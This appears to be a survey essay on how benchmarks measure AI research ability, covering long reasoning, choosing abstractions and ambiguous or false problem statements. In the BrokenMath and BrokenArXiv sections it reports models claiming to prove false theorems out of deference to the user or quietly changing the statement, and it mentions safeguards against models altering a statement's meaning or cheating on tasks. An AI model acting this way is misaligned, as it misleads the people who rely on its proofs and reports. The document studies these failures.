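A model's accuracy can collapse to zero without a change in how it reasons. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. A system that got 99.9% of its moves right would solve the 10-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, 36% of the time. It would solve the 12-disk puzzle, which takes 4,095 moves, less than 2% of the time. Sinha and colleagues interpret the result similarly. They point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before making a mistake, so the failure seemed to be in carrying out the plan rather than finding it.

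*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, objects to the test. A complete list of moves can be longer than a model can output, so a low score may reflect the output limit rather than poor reasoning. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the marking software counted every response to them as a failure. The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty. One simple rule generates every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a puzzle with a short solution may require a long search.

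The point about unsolvable puzzles affects only the river-crossing results. The limit on output can't explain mistakes that a model made well before reaching it, though small chances of error that compound over many steps can. Neither objection shows that the models could have completed the long puzzles by hand. But a researcher who had to list 4,095 moves would write a short program, and a model with access to a computer can do the same. The Apple result is therefore weak evidence about research, except for work that a program can't do, such as an argument in which every step needs judgement.

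### CritPt: whole problems and checkpoints

CritPt, introduced in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), tests longer reasoning on material much closer to research. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 unpublished challenges based on their own work. Each challenge took an average of more than 40 hours of expert effort to create. The physicists compared the challenges to warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Software marks the final answers, which are usually long numbers or complicated formulas that are hard to guess.

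Zhu and colleagues also wrote 190 smaller questions, called checkpoints, two to four for each challenge. A model answered them in order in two versions of the test. In one version it had only its own earlier answers to work from, and in the other it received the correct answer to each checkpoint before moving on to the next.

| Model | Whole challenges | Checkpoints | Checkpoints with earlier answers supplied |
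|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5 with code | 10.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 with code and web search | 12.6% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

GPT-5 did almost three times as well on checkpoints as on whole challenges. Still, most of its failures seem to have come from the individual questions rather than the length of the challenges. As the last column shows, GPT-5 got four out of five checkpoints wrong even when it had the correct earlier answers and so could not carry a mistake forward.

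The one challenge that Zhu and colleagues published in full shows why the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The task is to find how accurate the output of an error-detecting quantum circuit is if each gate sometimes fails. The first two checkpoints are easier exercises about a simpler circuit, not steps in the solution, and the third repeats the challenge. Without tools, GPT-5 got the first two right in all five runs and the third wrong in all five, whether or not it had the earlier answers.

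With a tool for running code, GPT-5 solved the same challenge in four runs out of five. The circuit has five gates, and each can work properly or fail in 15 ways, which makes 16⁵ (about a million) combinations. A program can go through them all, while a solver without one needs a shortcut or a lot of careful algebra. GPT-5 probably understood the problem here but could not do the calculation reliably without code.

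Scores on whole challenges have since risen a great deal. According to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the original version with 35.7%, without a harness. The public grading server accepts only whole challenges, so the leaderboard does not show whether the gap between challenges and checkpoints has narrowed.

Even 35.7% may be much too low. Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the 54 CritPt challenges they kept after expert review. The same model had scored 32% on the public leaderboard, but the figures are not directly comparable because the audit counted a challenge as solved if any of four attempts was correct. A system with a 32% chance of solving each challenge would solve about 79% of them at least once in four attempts.

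Faulty questions and answer keys also led to some answers being marked wrong. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reported that the auditors reviewed 250 answers marked wrong across the six benchmarks and found genuine physics errors in only 12.

A corrected version of CritPt has since come out, and it lets models run code. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on its 40 hardest problems and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

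### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of tasks in hours instead of steps. It pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. The people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which its estimated chance of success is 50%.

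In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, though the comparison is less exact because the tasks changed.

An AI with a 27-hour horizon may still be too unreliable to trust with three days' work. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour, as in the compounding model, the AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR also estimates horizons at 80% reliability. These are shorter, but Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that they have also grown exponentially.

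Hours are an imperfect proxy for the number of dependent steps in a task. METR notes that AI agents usually take fewer actions than people on the tasks they complete, because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A task that takes a person 27 hours may therefore be a much shorter chain for a model. People also spend some of their time on repetitive work, whose steps hardly depend on each other.

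How easily errors build up also depends on the kind of work. A programmer can run the code after each change and fix whatever breaks, but a mathematician writing a long proof in ordinary prose has no such check. A model could have a time horizon of several days in software and a much shorter one in mathematics, or the reverse.

Estimates for long tasks have also relied on few examples. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. When METR (2026) updated the set in January, it raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and changed or removed other tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on.

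### How far the gap has closed

The gap has mostly closed for well-posed problems that would take an expert up to a day. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run code, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

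Marking only the answers can miss faulty derivations, but a model that often made mistakes in long calculations could hardly score 98%. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that Astra did no better on the original CritPt than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 32%. CritPt's makers describe their problems as warm-up exercises, so the low score probably reflects missing tools and faulty questions more than difficulty with long reasoning. Results on proofs also suggest that models can sustain long reasoning, since the best system solved nine of First Proof's ten October problems even though the limit on the human proofs had risen from five pages to 12.

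The evidence is weaker for projects that last weeks or months. In spring 2026, Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, reported that on some scientific tasks an AI system often completed 60–70% of the steps but failed to finish the task. Those results are several model generations old. Sous, who helped run the physics audit, thinks highly of the models' work on set problems but wrote in September that they still drift during a research project, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established.

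This is one physicist's impression, but no test described here measures work on that scale. OpenAI's claim still holds for projects of several weeks, although it is out of date for problems that take a day. Sous also complained that models often struggle to identify the next meaningful step even when they know the mechanics. Making models more reliable at each step would not fix that, because the difficulty is in deciding which steps to take.

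## Choosing the right abstractions

Choosing the right abstractions, another item on OpenAI's list, could mean at least four different abilities:

- **Recognising a known framework:** noticing that a problem belongs to an existing theory, like a solver who sees that the tile puzzle is a case of the Frobenius coin problem.
- **Translating a known argument:** adapting a proof to a setting that the original theorem does not cover.
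- **Understanding an unfamiliar definition:** working out what a new concept means and what follows from it.
- **Inventing a concept:** devising a definition or framework that makes a problem easier or opens up new ones.

First Proof's ten problems from June 2026 include a good example of each except invention.

### Recognising a framework

Problem 3, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, is about weighted sums of random variables. In gambling terms, someone splits a dollar among several independent bets. Each bet wins with probability *p* and returns the money staked on it, so the average return is *p* dollars. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the chance of getting back at least that average is *p* or more, however the gambler splits the dollar.

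Staking the whole dollar on one bet gives the gambler a chance of *p*. At *p* = 0.4, splitting it into three equal bets does worse. One win returns only 33 cents, so the gambler needs at least two, which has a 35.2% chance. The inequality therefore fails at *p* = 0.4.

Milojević and Sudakov's main idea was to connect this to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which doesn't involve probability. The conjecture is that if *n* numbers have a nonnegative total and *n* is at least 4*k*, then at least a fraction *k*/*n* of all groups of *k* of them also have a nonnegative total.

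The connection comes from subtracting 1/*n* from each of *n* stakes that add up to 1, which makes their total zero. A group of *k* reduced stakes has a non-negative total exactly when the original stakes in the group add up to at least *k*/*n*. The conjecture then gives a version of the gambler's inequality for *p* = *k*/*n* in which exactly *k* bets win, instead of each bet winning or losing independently. Milojević and Sudakov found a way around that difference and used Alexey Pokrovskiy's partial result on the conjecture to prove the inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it up to 1/3 could be as hard as proving the whole conjecture, which is almost 40 years old.

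The harness ProofCouncil came very close to the same idea. It reduced the problem to a condition on colourings that, after trivial rescaling, is an instance of the conjecture. But it did not connect this condition to the conjecture, so it never found Pokrovskiy's result. It still proved the inequality for *p* = 2/*k* for every whole number *k* ≥ 6, which Abouzaid and colleagues describe as apparently new. Neither result contains the other, because the human proof covers a continuous range of very small probabilities and ProofCouncil's covers isolated values such as 2/7.

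None of the other systems found the connection either. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness tried to prove the inequality up to 1/3, using lemmas that do not seem to appear in the papers they cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. Momus conjectured that the inequality holds only for 0 and for fractions of the form 1/*k*, but ProofCouncil's result for 2/7 disproves this.

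ProofCouncil missed the step that Milojević and Sudakov considered the most important, but no one could tell this from its verdict alone, which was a pass with minor revisions. The referees noticed because they knew the human solution and read the argument. All four systems failed to recognise the framework on this problem, although one of them still produced original mathematics.

### Translating an argument

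Problem 2 was a variant of Richard Schwartz's theorem that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The theorem assumes that the paper bends without stretching. In the variant, the strip consists of triangles, and the map into space distorts each one, shortening the edge on the strip's boundary and lengthening the other two. Schwartz chose this variant so that no system could apply the published theorem directly.

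The published proof still works with some changes. Its central step finds two line segments across the strip whose images in space are perpendicular and lie in the same plane. ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro adapted the argument to the distorted triangles, though they credited Schwartz poorly or not at all. Momus recognised the relevant paper but cited its theorem as though it already covered the new case, and the referees rejected its solution.

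Problem 10 also required translating an argument from one setting to another, and no system passed it. The human solution adapts a published argument about groups to von Neumann algebras, which are collections of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both had a workable strategy but failed to prove the technical steps. Problem 10 may have been harder than Schwartz's problem because a solver had to rebuild more of the argument. Schwartz's proof uses mostly undergraduate mathematics, while problem 10 needs specialised techniques, and its contributors warned that arguments about groups do not automatically generalise.

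After the February round, Kolda wrote in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that AI systems could often solve a problem even when the known solution used different terminology or was scattered across several sources. Their chances of success seemed to depend on how common the general approach was in the literature. The results on problems 2 and 10 fit this pattern, though two problems aren't enough to confirm it.

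### Understanding a new definition

Sucharit Sarkar based problem 7 on a geometric object that he and two colleagues had defined for a forthcoming paper. The definition starts with a string of letters and their inverses that cancels out completely, such as *a b b*⁻¹ *a*⁻¹. Arcs drawn above the string pair up the letters, following rules about which letters they can connect. Each drawing without crossings is a point of the object. A drawing with one crossing is an edge between the two drawings made by undoing the crossing in each of the two possible ways. Drawings with more crossings are squares, cubes and so on. The problem is to determine whether the object is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point.

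Sarkar expected the hard part to be understanding the definition, after which the object's properties would be fairly easy to work out. The mathematicians had proved a weaker property in about an hour, then spent two or three hours trying and failing to extend the proof. When they looked for a counterexample, they found one immediately.

All four systems also found a counterexample, and this was the only problem that all four passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found one for $13. ProofCouncil proved the most, showing that its example has the shape of a sphere, which is not contractible. So by June 2026, AI systems could work with at least one definition that they could not have seen in training.

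Specialised theorem provers, models trained to write Lean proofs, seem to have had more trouble. *TaoBench* (2026) gave them undergraduate problems in two equivalent versions, one using the standard definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and the other using definitions that the mathematician Terence Tao had built from scratch for a textbook. The provers did substantially worse with Tao's definitions. But Mathlib also contains many ready-made theorems about its own definitions, so the provers may have struggled more because they lacked those theorems than because they misunderstood the new concepts.

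### Why fixed questions supply the abstraction

The most inventive part of problem 7 was the definition, which the mathematicians had finished before any system saw the problem. The same is true of most benchmark items, because a grader needs a question with a checkable answer, and the writer can't state that question precisely without first choosing the concepts.

Question 6 from First Proof's February round shows how much the choice of abstraction matters. It concerns networks of points, some of which are joined by links. A group of points is *ε-light* if, for every way of assigning numbers to the points, the sum of squared differences across links inside the group is at most ε times the sum across all the network's links. Abouzaid and colleagues asked whether every network has an ε-light group that contains at least *c*ε of its points, for some fixed *c* above zero.

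A version that withholds the abstraction might read: *How large a group can you always choose from a network so that only a small part of the network lies inside the group?*

The solver now has to decide how to measure a "small part", and the obvious way is to count links. In a network of 1,000 people who all know one another, a group of 100 contains just under 1% of the links. But when ε = 0.01, an ε-light group in the same network can have only 10 members. Neither measure is wrong, and the better one depends on what the researcher wants to do with the group, so an answer key can't cover every good choice.

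Kolda, an applied mathematician, says the major part of the job is turning clients' vague problems into specific mathematical questions, which collaborators can often then answer.

Older models did much worse when a question withheld even part of this information. *Conjecturing* (2025) had GPT-4.1 translate mathematics problems into Lean. The model scored 78.8% when it could see the answer and 26.7% when it had to work the answer out. However, the benchmark withheld only the answer and still supplied all the concepts, and GPT-4.1 is several generations old.

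In June, First Proof's organisers wrote that they had no concrete proposals for an experiment to measure whether AI systems can produce good conjectures, definitions or frameworks.

### Planetary orbits

One indirect test is whether a model that makes correct predictions has formed the concept a scientist would use to explain them. Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force that also accounts for much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would take the same step.

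Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the simulated positions of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true values for our own solar system. This should have been easy for a model that already represented masses and distances, but the transformer's predictions were poor.

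In a larger version of the test, the researchers searched for the formula that best matched the model's force predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One used the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass and left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

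Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the transformer's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never learned an accurate map of space, which it needed to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

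The result then depended on how many past positions the model received. Its internal values closely encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's description, when it received 100, and the force, as in Newton's, when it received two. The Keplerian version predicted orbits more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise.

A benchmark that scored only predictions would therefore have scored Kepler's abstraction higher than Newton's. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to give the model a new task on which only one of them helps, as Vafa and colleagues tried to do. Both studies used small models trained only on orbits, so they offer evidence about how to test for a concept but little about the best systems of late 2026. Liu and colleagues also knew which concept they were looking for. They limited the model to two positions because Newton's law needs only two, but a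 scientist facing an unexplained phenomenon would not have that hint.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something similar with games. An AI agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it, without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier system scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in 2026. Later models didn't improve at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%.

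Then GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for both at several levels of reasoning effort:

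| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the lower scores probably reflect information it lost between requests more than an inability to work out the rules. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a large improvement over earlier models.

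Astra seems to build abstractions in these games. Its notes describe objects, rules and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand it made up as it played. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't simply trying everything.

But the right abstraction is easier to find in the games than in science. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A player can be sure that a compact set of rules exists and can test a guess immediately, whereas a scientist often has noisy data, slow experiments and no assurance that a simple rule exists.

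The games also require no specialist knowledge, whereas problem 3 depended on knowing an obscure conjecture from another part of mathematics. ARC Prize calibrated the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every one. Very few of those people could do research in mathematics or physics, so success at the games doesn't show that a person can do such research, and it may not show that an AI system can either.

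### Judging conjectures and definitions

In 2026, several groups tried to evaluate the concepts and conjectures that AI systems produce. Their main problem was that they had no answer key. Lean can check that a conjecture is well formed, and sometimes that it is true, but *From Solvers to Research* observes that passing these checks does not make a conjecture useful or new.

One way around this is to have AI systems rediscover known concepts. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) tested whether its system could formulate the Euler characteristic from data about polyhedra. This is the number of corners minus edges plus faces, which is 2 for every convex polyhedron (for a cube, 8 − 12 + 6). Commercial language models did poorly on a similar task, which was to notice the related concept of homology in the same data. But both concepts appear in many textbooks,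 so a system could succeed from memory.

Recent papers are a better source of hidden answers. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026), a model receives a redacted paper without its theorem and proposes one conjecture, which an evaluator can then compare with the theorem. But the model still receives the paper's objects and assumptions, so the human authors have already chosen much of the abstraction. A conjecture more interesting than the hidden theorem could also get a low score for being different.

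In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) asked judges which conjectures were worth pursuing. Two agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 each produced one conjecture from each of 30 papers. One agent had to map how related theorems build on one another, while the other could use any method.

The two agents' work on Wythoff Nim, a game in which players remove tokens from two piles, shows what the map could add. The starting paper proved that relabelling finitely many positions as won or lost only shifts the long-run pattern of losing positions by whole numbers. Both agents found that this failed for a family of related games. The unconstrained agent returned to the original game and proposed a narrower result. The mapping agent followed references to reach a 2009 paper in which the shift was fractional, and proposed one statement that covered both cases.

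Three language models compared each pair of conjectures. They preferred the mapping agent's conjecture in 50 comparisons and the other agent's in 29, with 11 ties. They rated the mapping agent's conjectures as more significant and insightful but less plausible. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the pairs for those papers without knowing which agent had produced each conjecture. He or she agreed with the models' majority on nine, compared with about six expected by chance.

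That is weak support for using models as judges, since it rests on one expert and 12 pairs. The preference for the mapping agent could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.13 when each paper counts once). Nobody has proved any of the conjectures, and Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preference, not eventual mathematical value.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes measuring a new concept's value by whether it helps to solve an open problem or whether mathematicians go on to use it, which evaluators could track through citations. This is close to how mathematicians judge one another's ideas but far too slow for testing a new model. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture came about twenty years after Thurston proposed the framework behind it.

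### Novel proofs as evidence

Some people would say that AI systems have already shown they can choose the right abstractions by solving problems in ways their authors did not expect. The June results support this view, since Abouzaid and colleagues found novel arguments in solutions to problems 3, 5 and 9.

Problem 5 is the best example of ProofCouncil choosing an abstraction well. The mathematicians who set it wrote that one term in their random equation was too irregular for several classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, so they used newer methods. ProofCouncil first controlled the irregular term with a tool called the stochastic sewing lemma, then finished the proof with a Girsanov argument, which the mathematicians had not expected to work.

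Problem 9 came closest to directly requiring an abstraction. Solvers had to find a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a collection of objects that each coefficient counts, just as 10 counts the possible pairs from five people. Three systems found correct interpretations, all different from each other and from the human one. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was simpler than the human version but more contrived. They also found the other two slightly unnatural, and one of those combined two objects with no real relation. All three passed with minor revisions, so the verdicts didn't reflect these differences in quality.

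These solutions are good evidence that AI systems can choose among existing frameworks, and that answering a fixed question can sometimes require that choice. They are weaker evidence of invention. In February, Abouzaid told Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, that the correct AI proofs had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". That description no longer fits ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, which relies on a lemma only a few years old. But a human mathematician, Khoa Lê, devised that lemma, and none of First Proof's questions required a system to invent a tool that others would want to use.

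## Ambiguous and faulty problem statements

Before choosing a framework, a researcher has to work out what the question is asking. OpenAI's list of abilities includes handling ambiguity in how a problem is worded, but OpenAI did not say what kind of ambiguity it had in mind. Small changes to the tile puzzle, with its packs of 6, 10 and 15, illustrate five ways in which a statement can be unclear or faulty:

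| Fault | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings | In how many ways can a customer buy exactly 31 tiles? | Answer both: one way if the order of the packs doesn't matter, six if it does |
| Missing premise | Packs come in three sizes, two of which are 6 and 10. What is the largest number that a customer cannot buy exactly? | Ask for the third size |
| False premise | Packs come only in sizes 6 and 10. What is the largest number that a customer cannot buy exactly? | Point out that there is no largest number, because every odd total is impossible |
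| Unintended easy reading | Find a number above which a customer can buy every total. | Notice that "a million" is correct but useless, and look for the smallest such number |
| Open-ended answer | Describe the totals that a customer cannot buy. | Choose a useful form, such as a list or a rule, and justify it |

A problem is underspecified if its wording allows more than one reading or leaves open what counts as an answer. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, use the word more narrowly, for problems that nobody can solve without another fact. They contrast these with semantically ambiguous problems, which can be solved under each reading. A solver can handle two readings by answering both, but has to ask for a missing fact. A problem with a false premise requires neither, because its statement is clear but wrong.

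### Why benchmarks remove ambiguity

Automatic marking requires one agreed answer. If the answer key for the 31-tile question lists 6, everyone who reasonably answered 1 loses marks. Question writers therefore add definitions and conditions until only one answer is left.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes the process for writing ArXivMath, a monthly set of final-answer questions drawn from new mathematics papers. A language model reads the abstracts and rejects about 95% of the papers. It then writes a question from each remaining paper, including every definition and assumption that a solver needs. A further check tests whether the answer is unique, and a human reviewer corrects any remaining errors. Each edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work.

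Even tests of incomplete questions start by removing ambiguous ones. For the school mathematics part of their benchmark, Li, Kim and Wang had people solve the complete problems first. They discarded any that were too ambiguous to solve or that people read differently from the original author, then deleted a fact from each of the rest.

First Proof has no answer key, but it also screens its problems. For the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues wanted high confidence that each problem was "comprehensible to an LLM". Screening makes sense in a test of proving, because a system that misunderstands a problem has not shown whether it could prove the result. But with screened problems, First Proof can't measure how often systems misunderstand a mathematician's first wording of a problem.

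### Problems that stayed open-ended

Some of First Proof's problems still left the solver to decide what to prove. Question 5 of the February round asked for a theorem characterising a certain property but did not state the theorem. Problem 9 of the June round, by Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer, asked for "a combinatorial interpretation" of a family of coefficients.

The coefficients are whole numbers that come from breaking an algebraic object into standard pieces, and the solver has to find something that they count. The problem did not specify what kind of objects would qualify, so a literal reading allows correct but uninformative answers, such as that a coefficient of 12 counts the whole numbers from 1 to 12.

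The referees accepted any substantial interpretation with a correct proof and discussed the interpretation's quality in their comments. Of the four submissions, they liked ProofCouncil's best. It used ordered set partitions, which split a set into groups and put the groups in order. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also used ordered set partitions but attached two whole numbers to each, and the referees found one of these numbers unnatural. The UCLA harness paired a permutation with an unrelated partition.

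All three passed because the grading rules accepted any correct, comprehensible solution, even one based on an unnatural interpretation. Momus suggested a strategy for finding an interpretation but never gave one, and its referees rejected its answer.

Problem 3, about splitting a dollar among bets, was open-ended in a less obvious way. It asked for which probabilities an inequality holds. A literal reader would try to find all of them, which the mathematicians who set the problem had not managed to do.

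The referees passed ProofCouncil's partial answer but rejected the one from Momus, whose argument was already in the literature. They had to know the literature to judge how much of a partial answer was enough, and they could hardly have made that judgment from a fixed answer key.

### Correct proofs of the wrong problem

The best evidence of what happens without careful screening comes from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online database of Paul Erdős's problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent based on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems the database still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

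Aletheia's own checking step left 212 solutions that might be correct. The human graders could not give a definite verdict on 12 of them, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. They sorted the other 200 as follows:

| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct solutions, 50 (79%) answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. The unintended reading often made the problem trivial. For eight of the other 13, a solution turned out to be in the literature already.

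Some statements were faulty because Erdős or the website had left out a condition or miscopied something. More often, Aletheia interpreted a technical term in a legitimate way that differed from the usage on Bloom's site. For example, two common operations are called convolution. Nobody had given Aletheia the site's definitions, which a mathematician working from the site would probably have looked up, so these errors reflect the experiment's set-up at least as much as the system's judgement.

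The 79% figure also greatly overstates how often a statement misleads a solver, since the 50 misread problems are only 7% of the 700. The intended problems were hard enough to have stayed open, so any that had an accidental easy version were much more likely to be answered correctly. These misread problems raised the apparent success rate to 9%, when the real one was just under 2%. Any test made of very hard problems has this weakness, because a system's few successes will tend to include the faulty items.

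A mathematician who finds a three-line proof of a problem that has been open for decades will first suspect that the problem was misstated. An AI system could do the same, but that would not have helped with Erdős problem 75. One version of the problem asks for an infinite network with two properties. First, giving linked points different colours must take ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. Second, among any *n* points, at least a fixed fraction must have no links between them.

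Aletheia built such a network with a substantial argument that needed one repair. Outside experts then pointed out that the network should also have only ℵ₁ points, and Aletheia's had more. Erdős had left out this condition in a 1995 paper, and the website had copied the problem accurately from there.

Feng and colleagues found that checking what the problems meant and searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the proofs. Their count of meaningful solutions was substantially higher before they did this.

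### Faulty items in published benchmarks

Benchmark writers make the same kinds of mistakes as Erdős did, and some remain after editing. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After a human review, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, revising 135 and removing 12. That figure includes errors other than unclear wording, so the share of ambiguous problems is probably lower.

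GPQA Diamond uses a different safeguard, keeping only questions that experts had answered correctly. An ambiguous question is less likely to pass this filter, because an expert may well read it differently from the writer. But the filter can't catch a mistake that the writer and the experts share.

To see how ambiguity affects scores, suppose that a third of a test's questions have two reasonable readings and that every system picks the intended one half the time. Systems then earn only five sixths of the marks they deserve:

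| Questions the system can solve | Score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 100% | 83% |

The systems keep the same order on average, but the gaps between their scores shrink. The best system loses marks only because it reads some questions differently from their writers. To score more than 83%, it would have to get better at guessing what the writers meant, or have seen the answers.

When a question is accidentally ambiguous, a system that identifies and explains both readings may score zero, just like one that misses the ambiguity, because the marking software checks only for the answer in the key. Such questions therefore add error to the score without measuring the ability to handle ambiguity that OpenAI described.

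### What a formal statement settles

Writing a question in Lean forces the writer to choose one reading, because the software rejects undefined terms. This can expose a missing condition early. But the writer can still choose the wrong reading, and Lean will then certify a proof of the wrong statement.

Suppose someone wants to state in Lean that a customer can buy any number of items above 29 in packs of 6, 10 and 15. A natural way to write this is that for every whole number *n* above 29, there are numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with 6*a* + 10*b* + 15*c* = *n*. If the writer declares *a*, *b* and *c* as integers instead of natural numbers, they can be negative. The theorem then has a one-line proof: take *a* = *n*, *b* = *n* and *c* = −*n*, since 6 + 10 − 15 = 1. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it doesn't show that the customer can buy *n* items, because it uses a negative number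 of 15-packs.

ArXivLean, a set of formal problems from the same group as ArXivMath, has two safeguards against this. A person experienced in Lean compares each formal statement with the claim in the original paper, and a program called Comparator prevents a model from altering the statement's meaning when it submits a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the September 2026 edition has 53 problems, of which Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35.8%.

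Neither safeguard would have caught the mistake in the 1995 paper's statement of Erdős problem 75, because an accurate translation would have reproduced it. Feng and colleagues argue that an expert still has to read the argument in ordinary language to judge whether a certified proof addresses the intended problem.

### False theorems

False theorems are easier to test with than vague questions, because any claimed proof must be wrong and the grader need not check its details. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) contains 501 plausible but false statements adapted from 2025 mathematics competition problems. One original problem asked for all functions that satisfy a certain equation. The altered version asked for a proof that a nonzero function satisfies it, although none does. A language model drafted the changes, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist edited them.

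GPT-5 did best of the eleven models, but it still produced "proofs" of 28.5% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.1%. Most models did worse when they could not solve the original problem. Among the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 claimed to prove 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original and 47.2% when it could not. This pattern is worrying for research, where the solver usually doesn't know in advance how to solve the problem.

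The models' failures seemed to come as much from deferring to the user as from mathematical mistakes. When Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it, the rate fell by 34.4 percentage points. When they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried to 97.7% of the time.

BrokenArXiv is a newer version of this test at research level. Since August 2026, it has used claims that a recent paper refuted, such as a conjecture that turned out to be false. The model receives the claim with a request to try to prove it, and a model grader gives the response up to three points:

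- **0 points:** it claims to prove the false statement.
- **1 point:** it quietly proves a different statement, for example by adding an assumption and calling it standard.
- **2 points:** it admits that it changed the statement, or that it could not prove it.
- **3 points:** it says that the statement is false.

A system that always gave up would score 66.7%. The October results show how little a model's score on ordinary questions can reveal about its behaviour on faulty ones:

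| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
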